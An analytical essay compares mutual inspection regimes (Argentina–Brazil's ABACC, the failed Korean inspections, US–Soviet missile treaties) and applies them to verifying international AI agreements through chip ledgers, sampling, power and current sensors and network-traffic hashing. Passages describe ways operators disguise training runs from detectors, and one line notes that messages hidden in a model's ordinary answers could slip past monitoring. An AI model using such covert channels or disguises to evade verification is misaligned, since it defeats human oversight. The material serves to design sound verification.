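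Argentina and Brazil built most of their trust before they agreed to mutual inspection. They founded ABACC twelve years after their worst dispute ended, and Brazil turned down several proposals for mutual inspection in between. But they still did not fully trust each other in 1991, and the United States and the Soviet Union managed to inspect each other with much less trust.

### A dam, then a nuclear accord

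The worst dispute between Argentina and Brazil was over the huge Itaipu dam, which Brazil and Paraguay were building on the Paraná River a few miles upstream of the Argentine border. Argentina feared that it would leave too little water for a dam planned downstream. The dispute lasted from the mid-1960s to 1979 and reached the United Nations. By the late 1970s, Argentina and Brazil both had military governments, their armed forces had plans for a war with each other, and both countries were working on technology that could produce material for a nuclear bomb.

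Foreigners proposed inspection twice during the dispute. In 1974 West German officials, who hoped to sell reactors to Brazil, suggested SUDATOM, a South American inspectorate modelled on Euratom. *"A verification cotton" between crystals* (2025), which draws on Argentine, Brazilian and German archives, reports that the Brazilians were unconvinced. In 1977 Paul Findley, a Republican congressman from Illinois, travelled to both capitals to propose that the two countries inspect each other. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler, 2015) reports that Argentina was interested but Brazil's foreign ministry immediately dismissed the plan.

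When Brazil's foreign minister set out the benefits of nuclear cooperation with Argentina in 1974, President Ernesto Geisel wrote on the memorandum that cooperation would have to wait until the two countries had resolved their "pending issues", including Itaipu.

Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay settled the dispute on 19 October 1979 with an agreement on water levels that let both dams go ahead. Seven months later Geisel's successor, General João Figueiredo, went to Buenos Aires, the first visit by a Brazilian head of state since 1935. He and General Jorge Videla signed a nuclear cooperation accord, which their governments had failed to draft at least four times since 1967. The accord led to exchanges between technical experts but did not provide for inspections, and Dunlap notes that neither country promised to give up the option of building a weapon.

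### War, and two secret plants

In 1982 Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands (Malvinas) and lost a war with Britain over them. Brazil stayed officially neutral but helped Argentina. It took over Argentine consular work in London, gave the Argentine navy logistical support and made it harder for British warships to refuel on the Brazilian coast. Argentina and Brazil then revised their military doctrines to give more weight to threats from outside the continent. By 1984 Argentina's military academies had stopped teaching that Brazil was the most likely enemy, according to *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* (Spektor 2015).

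The defeat also brought down Argentina's military government. Just before it left office, in November 1983, it announced that it could enrich uranium at Pilcaniyeu, a plant it had kept secret. It had written to Figueiredo beforehand, and he replied with congratulations. A diplomat at the Brazilian embassy checked this claim without needing access to the plant, by examining its electricity supply, and concluded that the supply could not power enough compressors to enrich uranium on a significant scale.

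Brazil's nuclear establishment nonetheless stepped up its own enrichment work. When it succeeded in 1987, President José Sarney sent an envoy to tell Argentina before he told the public.

Raúl Alfonsín became Argentina's elected president in December 1983, and Sarney, also a civilian, took over in Brazil in 1985. Civilian rule did not bring inspection quickly. In 1984 a Brazilian diplomat unofficially suggested that the two countries jointly renounce nuclear explosions. Argentina agreed, but Brazil's foreign ministry found no support elsewhere in the government and had to withdraw the idea. Argentina proposed mutual inspections in May 1985, again without success. That October, Argentina reported that a Brazilian military aircraft had twice changed course to fly over Pilcaniyeu.

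The two presidents met in November 1985 at Foz do Iguaçu, near the border. Alfonsín asked to see the Itaipu dam and went there with Sarney, a clear sign that Argentina considered the old dispute closed. Alfonsín also wanted their joint declaration to mention "bilateral safeguards". The Brazilians refused but accepted a joint working group.

Sarney visited Pilcaniyeu in July 1987. In April 1988 Alfonsín visited the Brazilian navy's enrichment plant at Iperó, where the two presidents signed a declaration. (One chapter of the book by Mallea and colleagues places Alfonsín's visit at Resende in 1986, but the book's introduction and chronology both give Iperó in 1988.) In November 1988 Sarney toured an Argentine reprocessing plant at Ezeiza.

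These tours verified very little, because the presidents did not measure any nuclear material. But once a government has shown a neighbour's president around a secret plant, it can no longer deny that the plant exists, and it will find it harder to turn away his technicians. Rex Nazareth, the head of Brazil's nuclear commission, advised Sarney against inviting Alfonsín in return because he feared growing pressure for transparency.

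### Cotton between crystals

Carlos Menem of Argentina and Fernando Collor of Brazil finished what their predecessors had started. In September 1990 Collor went to Cachimbo, a military base in the Amazon, and threw a spadeful of lime on what the armed forces had intended as a nuclear test site. In November he and Menem declared a common nuclear policy that called for a bilateral inspection agency and a safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

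The governments dropped the original plan for the two national commissions to inspect each other's plants directly because they worried that any anomaly one commission found could turn into a conflict. Bernardino Campos, a former Brazilian naval officer, compared ABACC to cotton placed between two crystals, the national programmes and the IAEA. The governments would have needed ABACC less if they had fully trusted each other and the IAEA.

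Suspicion persisted after 1991. Spektor cites a leaked 2009 American embassy cable in which Argentine officials discussed what they would do if Brazil left ABACC or developed a nuclear weapons capability. They said Argentina would show what it could do by building some advanced but peaceful technology, such as a nuclear-powered icebreaker.

The two governments therefore accepted inspection when they trusted each other enough to allow it but not enough to do without it. It has probably helped keep the remaining suspicion at a level both can tolerate, but it did not start their friendship.

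### From a bilateral promise to the NPT

Argentina and Brazil took on wider commitments only after their bilateral treaty. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean, dates from 1967, and the NPT opened for signature in 1968. Neither country was fully bound by either treaty before 1994:

| Commitment | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral treaty and ABACC in force | December 1991 | December 1991 |
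| Quadripartite Agreement in force | March 1994 | March 1994 |
| Treaty of Tlatelolco in force | January 1994 | May 1994 |
| Accession to the NPT | 10 February 1995 | 18 September 1998 |

Published dates differ, mostly because joining a treaty takes several steps. Dunlap says both countries ratified Tlatelolco in 1994. That is correct for Argentina, and Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor gives the same year. But Brazil had ratified the treaty in 1968, on the condition that it would be bound only when every eligible state had joined. It waived that condition in 1994.

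The NPT has three depositaries, the governments that receive accession documents. In its letter to the United Nations (1995), Argentina explained that it had delivered its document in Washington on 10 February and in London on 17 February, but had yet to deliver it in Moscow. The earliest date counts as the date of accession. The Dutch government register Overheid.nl uses it in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, and Clinton (1995) welcomed the accession that same day in *Statement on Argentina's Accession to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. Accounts of when Brazil joined give July, September or December 1998, because its Congress approved the NPT in July, the government acceded in September, and a decree of 7 December published the treaty in Brazilian law.

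The order in the table is a little misleading as a plan for others. Argentina and Brazil both thought the NPT unfair to countries without nuclear weapons, and they supported bilateral inspection partly to avoid joining it. Argentina changed its mind first, hoping that joining would give it better access to foreign technology. Brazil joined more than three years later, and some of its officials still regret the decision.

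By then, they also had to give up little to join, because the Quadripartite Agreement already covered all their nuclear material. The IAEA later accepted that the agreement met their safeguards obligations under the NPT. Both treaties had existed for more than 20 years and most of their eventual members had already joined, so Argentina and Brazil were moving from a bilateral system into a global one that other countries had built.

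### What changed their minds

The return to democracy, the most popular explanation, is only half right. Generals settled the dam dispute and signed the 1980 accord, and Mallea and colleagues conclude that cooperation came before democracy, which then deepened it. But no inspections took place until both countries had directly elected presidents. In Brazil, Sarney became president after an indirect election and the death of the president-elect, Tancredo Neves, and he depended on the armed forces. His successor, Collor, won a popular vote and agreed to inspections within months of taking office. Civilian control may therefore explain the inspections better than it explains the cooperation that made them possible.

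Personal relations between the presidents clearly helped at some moments. Figueiredo had lived in Argentina as a child while his family was in exile, and he was determined to resolve the Itaipu dispute in his first year. Sarney's adviser Rubens Ricupero remembered a sincere friendship between Sarney and Alfonsín, although the book's editors say the two men were not especially friendly at first and had no common language. Several witnesses doubted that Neves, who was more suspicious of Argentina, would have moved as quickly as Sarney. Yet Menem and Collor, who had no part in that relationship, completed the agreement.

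ABACC's directors prefer to credit the engineers, as does Luers in *Nuclear Verification in the South American Cone*. The two countries' specialists had studied abroad together and met at IAEA conferences. Jorge Cosentino, who ran Argentina's Atucha power station, showed Brazilian visitors around it in 1973 and 1974. These contacts help explain how a small group drafted the SCCC in about a year. But the engineers were already on good terms in the 1970s, when their governments would not cooperate, so good relations between engineers were not enough to bring about mutual inspection.

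Money became more important towards the end. Both countries faced inflation and heavy debts, and their finance ministries thought the nuclear programmes wasted public funds and put off foreign investors. Menem and Collor had both promised to fix the economy. These economic pressures were a good reason to cut the nuclear programmes and make them look harmless, but they don't explain why Argentina and Brazil chose to inspect each other when the IAEA could have done the whole job.

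Shared resistance to outside pressure best explains why Argentina and Brazil accepted mutual inspection. A 1978 American law blocked nuclear exports to countries that did not put all their nuclear activities under safeguards, and both countries lost access to technology they wanted. Mutual inspection let them reassure foreigners without signing the NPT. The United States also came to support the idea. In January 1984 an American diplomat told an Argentine colleague that nuclear relations would "improve substantially" if the two countries publicly renounced nuclear explosives, and suggested mutual inspections.

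Much of the evidence here comes from former officials, so it calls for some caution. Mallea and colleagues warn that the negotiators tended to remember cooperation as smoother than the documents show. Both governments also benefit from a story of uninterrupted success, because they cite ABACC when they want to resist further demands from the IAEA.

Still, the explanations fit together fairly well. The dam settlement removed the main obstacle, American pressure gave both governments a reason to act together, and presidents with stronger mandates could overrule officers who wanted to keep their plants secret.

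### Were they ever close to a nuclear arms race?

Historians disagree about how dangerous the rivalry was. Spektor attributes the more alarming view to João Resende-Santos and Charles Kupchan, who see the rivalry as a security dilemma, in which each country's precautions look like threats to the other. Resende-Santos argues that by 1976 strategists on both sides had concluded that both countries could build nuclear weapons. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought both had major incentives to do so.

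James Doyle, John Redick and others argue that neither country was ever very frightened of the other. The newer research supports them. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) concluded that the political rivalry "never developed into a nuclear rivalry in the first place". Brazil's calm reaction to Pilcaniyeu fits this view, as does Argentina's reaction in 1986, when the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* revealed the shafts at Cachimbo. Argentina had known about the site and chose not to let it disrupt the talks.

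Some evidence points the other way. A serving Brazilian army general, Leônidas Gonçalves, was reported in 1985 to support building nuclear weapons, and Argentina's ambassador asked for a meeting to find out whether this was official policy. In 1990 Brazil's science minister revealed that the armed forces had given Collor a 50-page plan for a weapons programme. Brazil's calm in 1983 also depended on its belief that Pilcaniyeu was too small to matter. Mallea and colleagues leave open how Brazil would have reacted to an industrial-scale plant.

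Argentina and Brazil probably were not in a nuclear arms race, though one could have started later. That makes ABACC a weaker precedent for enemies than it first appears, because it would show that inspection can work between neighbours who are suspicious of each other but not afraid.

The alarming view, that the rivalry eased mainly because Argentina became too weak to compete, isn't much more encouraging for anyone who wants to copy the model. Argentina had nearly gone to war with Chile in 1978, lost to Britain in 1982 and seen its economy shrink, so it had good reason to tie a stronger Brazil into an agreement. Few governments would choose to reach mutual inspection that way. Whichever view is right, inspection sustained an existing improvement in relations but did not cause it.

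ABACC's directors disagreed when Dunlap asked whether other countries could copy it. Orpet Peixoto thought that parts of the system could work even in the Middle East. Sonia Fernández Moreno was doubtful because she thought the trust among engineers had grown out of a particular history. They agreed that ABACC had needed compatible technical systems, political and military confidence, and two governments willing to accept strict inspection. Almost none of these conditions existed in Korea in the early 1990s.

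### Korea's inspections that never began

North and South Korea agreed on mutual nuclear inspection on 31 December 1991, five months after Argentina and Brazil signed their treaty. Conditions looked promising because the United States had announced in September that it would withdraw its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons from overseas, and on 18 December South Korea's president, Roh Tae-woo, had said there were no nuclear weapons left in the South.

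The Joint Declaration on the Denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula came into force in February 1992. It went further than the South American treaty by banning plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing used fuel. But its inspection clause left almost everything open. Each side would inspect sites that it chose and the other agreed to, under procedures that a joint commission would work out later.

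The commission started work in March and hoped for inspections by the summer, but the two sides could not agree on which sites to open. South Korea wanted equal numbers of inspections in North and South, including at military bases, and the right to make some visits to suspected sites at short notice. North Korea wanted to search all American bases in the South for American weapons. In return it offered access to its nuclear centre at Yongbyon, but it refused to open its own military bases or accept short-notice visits.

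North and South Korea could each call their position fair. South Korea wanted the same number of inspections on both sides. North Korea wanted inspections to match suspicions, and argued that the world had one suspicion, about Yongbyon, while it had one about every American base in the South. Argentina and Brazil had no such difficulty, because both had reactors, fuel factories and enrichment plants that one set of rules could cover. Korea had the further difficulty that the suspected weapons in the South belonged to the United States, which was not a party to the declaration.

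Meanwhile, North Korea's safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect in April 1992, and IAEA inspectors arrived in May. North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The IAEA's samples indicated that it had done so several times and so probably had more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea then had a stronger reason to keep South Korean inspectors out.

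In October the United States and South Korea announced that they would resume Team Spirit, a large annual military exercise they had cancelled that year as a gesture. The inspection talks collapsed over the winter. In March 1993, after the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two sites thought to hold nuclear waste, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

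South Korea's demands look ambitious for a first step. ABACC's predecessors began with lists of declared plants and stocks, and a similar start in Korea might at least have let some inspectors in. But inspections limited to declared plants would probably have missed the two waste sites, which the IAEA most wanted to see. North Korea seems to have wanted to keep the option of a weapon, and no inspection procedure could have solved that.

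The two Koreas also made the mistake of signing a promise first and discovering afterwards that they disagreed about what it meant. Argentina and Brazil had drafted the SCCC and started provisional inspections before they signed their treaty.

### Enemies who counted each other's missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other when they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. The treaty banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. By mid-1991 they had eliminated 2,692 missiles, and each side's inspectors had checked the other's work.

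The two governments first exchanged lists of missiles, launchers and sites. Inspectors then visited the sites to check the lists, watched the missiles being destroyed and returned to confirm that bases had closed. After that, each side could make up to 20 short-notice visits a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, a total of 185 per side over 13 years.

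Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile factories. The Americans were at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, and the Soviets were at Magna, Utah. Votkinsk made a long-range missile that the treaty allowed, but one of the missile's stages looked much like part of the banned SS-20. The inspectors could measure what came out and X-ray the canisters, but they could not enter the factory.

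Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted to be inspected everywhere. American negotiators originally asked for visits to almost any suspicious site. When the Soviet Union became willing to agree in 1987, the United States had second thoughts about allowing Soviet inspectors into its own defence plants, and the treaty confined inspections to sites connected with the missiles. The two governments could agree on this limit because they wanted to keep similar secrets. Five years later, South Korea and North Korea failed to agree on a similar limit.

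The United States and the Soviet Union didn't need much trust to accept inspections of their missiles. Missiles are large and easy to count, and satellites could watch for new bases between visits. Because the whole class of missiles was banned, a single one in the wrong place would show a violation. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, also wanted to cut military spending and had already dropped his country's old objection to on-site inspection. In 1986 the Soviet Union had accepted inspections of military exercises under an agreement among 35 states in Stockholm.

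The START treaties extended inspection to long-range missiles, submarines and bombers. START I took effect in 1994 and provided for a dozen types of inspection. New START took effect in 2011 and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. In some of these, inspectors chose a missile and counted the objects on its front end, while covers hid the warheads' design.

These inspections hardly ever spread to new countries. INF inspectors visited bases in European countries that hosted the missiles, including Britain and West Germany, but the hosts only gave permission and had no right to inspect Soviet sites in return. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine became parties to START I because some Soviet weapons were on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up. In 2007 the United States and Russia invited other countries to join the INF Treaty's ban, and none did. Britain, France and China never joined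 any of these treaties.

Conventional weapons are a partial exception. A 1990 treaty let 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact inspect each other's tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe. But those countries negotiated it separately, within two existing alliances, so it did not extend the missile inspections to more countries.

The inspections ended in different ways. INF Treaty inspections stopped in 2001, as planned, although the ban continued. The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019, 18 years after inspections had stopped. START I's inspections ended when the treaty expired in 2009. New START's inspections paused for the pandemic in March 2020 and never resumed, because relations collapsed after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia suspended its participation in 2023,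 and the treaty expired in February 2026.

These enemies inspected each other for more than 30 years, with a gap after START I expired, which shows that governments don't have to be friends before they accept inspection. But the inspections never became independent of the two governments' relationship, as ABACC's have to some extent, and they had no joint agency to keep them going when one side stopped cooperating.

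### Three cases side by side

The marks below describe each pair's situation when it agreed to inspections, in 1991 for the Latin American and Korean cases and in 1987 for the superpowers.

| Condition | Argentina and Brazil | North and South Korea | United States and Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main political dispute already settled | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Both governments freely elected | Present | Absent | Absent |
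| Strong outside pressure to accept inspection | Present | Present | Absent |
| Good view of the other side without inspectors | Absent | Absent | Present |
| Years of technical talks beforehand | Present | Absent | Present |
| Similar things to inspect on each side | Present | Absent | Present |
| Detailed inspection rules before the agreement took effect | Present | Absent | Present |
| Both sides willing to give up what the agreement banned | Present | Probably absent | Present |
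| **Inspections took place** | **Yes** | **No** | **Yes** |

The table is more useful for ruling conditions out than for proving that they matter. The superpowers inspected each other without settling the Cold War and without two elected governments, so neither condition can be essential for every kind of inspection. Strong outside pressure failed in Korea, so it isn't sufficient. Even these conclusions need care, because the superpowers were counting missiles, while ABACC checks a whole civil nuclear industry, which may require more goodwill.

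Four conditions are present in both successes and absent in the failure, so the table cannot show which of them mattered. Similar plants might matter a great deal and years of technical talks hardly at all, or the reverse. Perhaps only willingness to give up the banned item matters, and willing governments find the time to write detailed rules. With three cases and two possible marks, a row can show only eight patterns, so adding more conditions would mostly produce more identical rows.

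The marks are also judgements made in hindsight. Many diplomats were hopeful about North Korea in January 1992, and it is easier to call the country unwilling to give up nuclear weapons now that it has them.

India and Pakistan, a fourth case, have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January since 1992, through several military crises, but have never inspected each other's sites. Dunlap wonders whether an agency like ABACC might work there, since both have nuclear weapons and so neither would be opening up to a stronger kind of state. The two countries have similar things to inspect and have exchanged lists for more than 30 years. If they still refuse inspectors, those two conditions matter less than the table suggests.

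## What inspectors could count in AI

Argentina and Brazil could weigh uranium, and the United States and the Soviet Union could count missiles. AI inspectors would also need something to count or measure. The main candidates are AI chips, the electricity they use, the training runs that produce a model, the model's weights, and its results on safety tests.

Training means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until a model performs well. For the largest models, this takes thousands of chips and several weeks or months. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far fewer chips per user, but popular models have many users. Both need compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips in data centres.

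| Candidate | Can inspectors count it? | Can the owner copy it? | Can the owner hide it? | Can the owner move it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, one by one | No, new ones need a chip factory | Yes, at small sites | Yes, by lorry |
| Data-centre power | Yes, with a meter | No | Partly, by generating it on site | Not quickly |
| Training runs | Only through records or sensors | Yes, at the full cost of the chips' time | Yes, among other work | Yes, to other data centres |
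| Model weights | No, because nobody knows how many copies exist | Yes, almost for free | Yes, on a few drives | Yes, over a network |
| Evaluation results | Yes, but a score proves little by itself | Yes | Yes, by not reporting them | Yes |

Model weights are the worst candidate because someone can steal them by copying them, which leaves nothing missing. If someone steals a kilogram of plutonium, the plant's material balance is a kilogram short. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and monitoring that centre closely, which might work but would guard the weights rather than account for them.

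An inspector who receives a good score from a safety evaluation needs to know that the developer tested the model it actually uses, and that the test measures something important. A protected area inside a chip could run a test that both sides had approved and keep each side's secrets from the other. But in 2024 Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips were secure enough against a determined government, and thought the science of evaluation was still at an early stage.

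Chips are the closest thing in AI to nuclear material, because they are physical, expensive and hard to make. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, only three firms make the fast memory those processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. They think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips.

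### A ledger for 100,000 chips

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for an AI version of each of 24 IAEA tools. Her equivalent of a nuclear plant's inventory is a confidential "Hardware Inventory Report", which lists the chips, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems in a data centre. She rates it as hard to introduce today because no international body has the power to demand it. But two governments could exchange such lists without an international body, as India and Pakistan do for their nuclear sites.

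A chip ledger would work like a material balance. For a made-up company over one quarter:

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Physical stock at the start | 98,000 |
| Received | + 6,000 |
| Shipped out or scrapped | − 4,000 |
| Book stock | 100,000 |
| Physical stock at the end | 99,000 |
| Missing | 1,000 |

Accounting for chips is easier in one respect than accounting for plutonium. Chips are separate items, like the fuel assemblies in a reactor, so the difference between the recorded and counted totals should be exactly zero.

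Scrap would be a weak point in any count of chips. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, use data from Meta to estimate one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 hours a chip runs. At that rate, 100,000 chips would have about 48 failures a day, or 17,500 a year. If one failure in ten meant throwing a chip away, 1,750 chips would be written off as scrap every year, and inspectors would want to see them.

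Nobody wants to open every server to look for 100,000 chips, so inspectors would check a random sample. The number they need is roughly:

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

N is the number of chips on the list, n is the number to check, and d is the number of missing chips that inspectors want to be able to detect. β is the accepted chance that inspectors find nothing wrong when d chips are missing.

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 declared chips are missing, and inspectors accept a 5% chance of failing to detect this. Then β^(1/d) is 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.99701, and n is 100,000 × 0.00299, so checking about 300 chips is enough. The exact calculation gives 298. The IAEA also uses an approximation, and according to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the exact method never reduces the sample by more than three items in cases that matter for safeguards.

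Three hundred sounds low, but each check has a 1% chance of landing on a missing chip, and 300 checks in a row will rarely all land on chips that are there. The proportion missing matters much more than the length of the list. A company with a million chips, 10,000 of them missing, would also need about 300 checks. Smaller gaps need many more:

| Missing chips, out of 100,000 | Checks for a 10% chance of missing the gap | 5% chance | 1% chance |
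|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 230 | 300 | 460 |
| 100 | 2,300 | 2,950 | 4,500 |
| 10 | 20,600 | 25,900 | 36,900 |

The calculation assumes that the company submits its list before it learns which chips the inspectors will check, and that the inspectors can recognise a dummy chip or a false serial number. A company with several data centres might show the same chips twice, much as a nuclear operator could borrow material from another plant, so inspectors would have to visit the sites at the same time or seal the racks between visits.

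AI has no agreed equivalent of the IAEA's 8 kg threshold for plutonium, so inspectors have no standard for judging whether a gap of 1,000 chips is dangerous. As a rough guide, an H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia launched in 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and training might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, a thousand H100s could do 10^24 operations in about a month and 10^25 in about ten months. The most powerful models of 2024 took about 10^25 operations to train, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024).

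Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Under the highest limit, 1,000 H100s would need almost 80 years to break the rule, so inspectors could ignore a gap of that size in their count. Under the lowest, the same chips would need a month.

### Chips that nobody declared

Inspectors can use a ledger, like a material balance, to check only what is recorded in it, and AI records would start with a large gap. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, a research organisation, which estimates that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but it has located the facilities for only 15% of the 20.2 million.

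The 15% understates how many chips could be traced, because Epoch looked only for large sites it could confirm from public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million chips, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Those could still fill a hundred sites with 10,000 chips each.

How easy a site is to find depends mostly on its cooling. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One with 1,000 H100s has coolers like those on a hospital or hotel roof. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a single analysis, in which a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, but the sample included only four of those.

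By the rough calculation above, 10,000 H100s could do 10^25 operations in about a month. Somebody could therefore train a model on the scale of 2024's largest at a site near the limit of what satellites can reliably find. If the owner tried to conceal it, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone could rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though hiding the larger number would be difficult.

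One argument that AI can be inspected is that large data centres are physically visible and few enough to visit. According to a 2023 estimate, between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide were above 10 megawatts. There are certainly more now, but Euratom's roughly 130 inspectors covered a similar number of nuclear installations in 2016. The argument is much weaker for sites below 10 megawatts, because there were between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts.

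Inspectors could also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for buildings, because so few companies make the chips. It would not cover chips sold before the agreement, but those would age, and nobody could replace them without buying from a monitored factory.

Inspectors can also draw on outside intelligence. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that nuclear inspections built around declared sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and that tips from national intelligence agencies help the IAEA decide where to look. He also finds that other countries discovered the secret programmes, or their owners abandoned them, before any of them produced a weapon. This is encouraging, but nobody can count the programmes that remain secret. The United States and China would have an advantage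 over the IAEA, because each already has large intelligence services watching the other.

### What are the declared chips doing?

An inspector who finds all 100,000 chips in a data centre still doesn't know what they are computing. A plutonium store is in order if it holds the right amount of plutonium, but the right number of chips could be in use to answer customers' questions or to train a banned model, and an inspector walking through the building couldn't tell which.

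A second ledger could track the chips' time. Over 30 days, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. The operator declares what it used them for, and the inspectors try to show that too few unexplained hours remain for a banned training run. If the chips are H100s, a training run of 10^24 operations takes about 700,000 chip-hours, or 1% of the month's total, so the inspectors would have to account for 99% of the time to rule one out. With a million chips they would have to account for 99.9%, so the task gets harder as the facility grows, as it does at large reprocessing plants.

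Researchers tested several ways of checking these declarations in 2026. The most direct method measures the electric current a chip draws. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the supply of a single Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. Kimpson used examples of permitted work (generating text, reading prompts and idling) to train a detector to flag everything else, without giving it any examples of model training.

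The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. In a continuous test it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate, but if every chip in a data centre of 100,000 produced one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get more than 11,000 an hour. They would probably have to ignore alarms from single chips and look for many at once, which is reasonable because large training runs use many chips together.

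The detector also depends on its recording of permitted work, which inspectors have to make on the operator's own chips. If the recording leaves out a legitimate activity, the alarm goes off almost constantly and somebody will notice, but if the operator corrupts the recording, the detector can miss training without any sign that it has failed. Kimpson tested the detector with a small model on one chip, and didn't test it against an operator who had studied it and adapted.

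Earlier detectors learned from examples of AI training. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97% accuracy using a chip's electrical current, and that Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% using the chip's usage data. Both fell below 50% against some unfamiliar disguises, although an additional test brought Gargiulo and Kulp's detection back to at least 98%.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tried to detect training with one power meter for a whole facility instead of a sensor on every chip. In most large training runs, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so the facility's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Their method tracks this rhythm as it drifts and needs only two readings a second.

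In simulations, the meter detected at least 96% of training runs that nobody had tried to hide, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best of eight hiding methods concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter caught at least 87% of the runs that used it. In small experiments, this method also required 93% to 267% more compute to produce an equally good model. A one-month run would therefore take roughly two to four months on the same chips, giving inspectors more time to catch it.

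These numbers are promising, but they come from simulated data centres. The meter also detects a rhythm rather than training itself, so other work with a similar rhythm would set it off. Both tests check whether somebody is training a large model on machines declared for other work. If the agreement allowed some large training runs and banned others, inspectors couldn't use a power meter to tell them apart.

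Checking that would require evidence of the computation itself. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world to record hashes of all the traffic, which are short codes that identify a piece of data without revealing it. The inspectors keep the hashes and the operator keeps the data. The inspectors then pick some hashes at random, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility. The facility repeats the computation and checks that it gives the declared result. The inspectors learn whether the records match but don't see the data. Both sides can watch the device through optical splitters, so neither has to trust the other's electronics.

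The sampling arithmetic works here too. If 1% of the records are false, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of including at least one false record. Nobody has built the device, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. The device would mainly stop the results of secret work from leaving rather than prevent the work, and they have not fully solved the problem of messages hidden in a model's ordinary answers.

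Chips could also keep their own records. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list this as one of six possible layers of verification, along with network devices, power sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. In July 2025 they thought a government could probably get around the technical layers until researchers had made much more progress. The layers that depend on people need little preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work if employees were loyal.

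| Method | Evidence so far | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Long experience with nuclear inventories | Ready if governments grant access |
| Current sensor on each chip | Test on one chip (Kimpson, 2026) | Laboratory stage |
| Power meter for a facility | Simulation (Kimpson and colleagues, 2026) | Needs a test at a real data centre |
| Hashes of network traffic | Design (Cankaya and colleagues, 2026) | Not built |
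| Records kept by the chips | Some security features in common use | Not secure against governments in mid-2025 |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Used in other fields | Could start soon, with uncertain results |

An early survey by Wasil and colleagues in 2024 listed ten verification methods, mostly by analogy with other fields. Later that year, Scher and Thiergart thought that inspectors could start counting chips at once but that most other methods needed years of research. They expected it to be difficult to tell what a chip was doing from its power use. The 2026 tests suggest they may have been a little too pessimistic about that, but the tests covered only one chip and a simulation, which is little evidence on which to base a treaty.

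### Where the comparison with plutonium breaks down

Inspectors would have to work faster with AI than with nuclear material because models are so quick to copy. Making plutonium metal into weapon components takes about a week, but copying a one-terabyte model over a fast (10-gigabit) connection takes about 13 minutes. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that an inspectorate which discovers a banned run after somebody has copied the model is too late to give a warning. It would have to catch the run while the chips were still working, so an annual stocktake would be useless for this purpose.

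A copied model still needs chips to run. Anyone who wanted to use it millions of times a day would need a large data centre, which inspectors could find. This helps less if a few copies on a small cluster could do serious harm.

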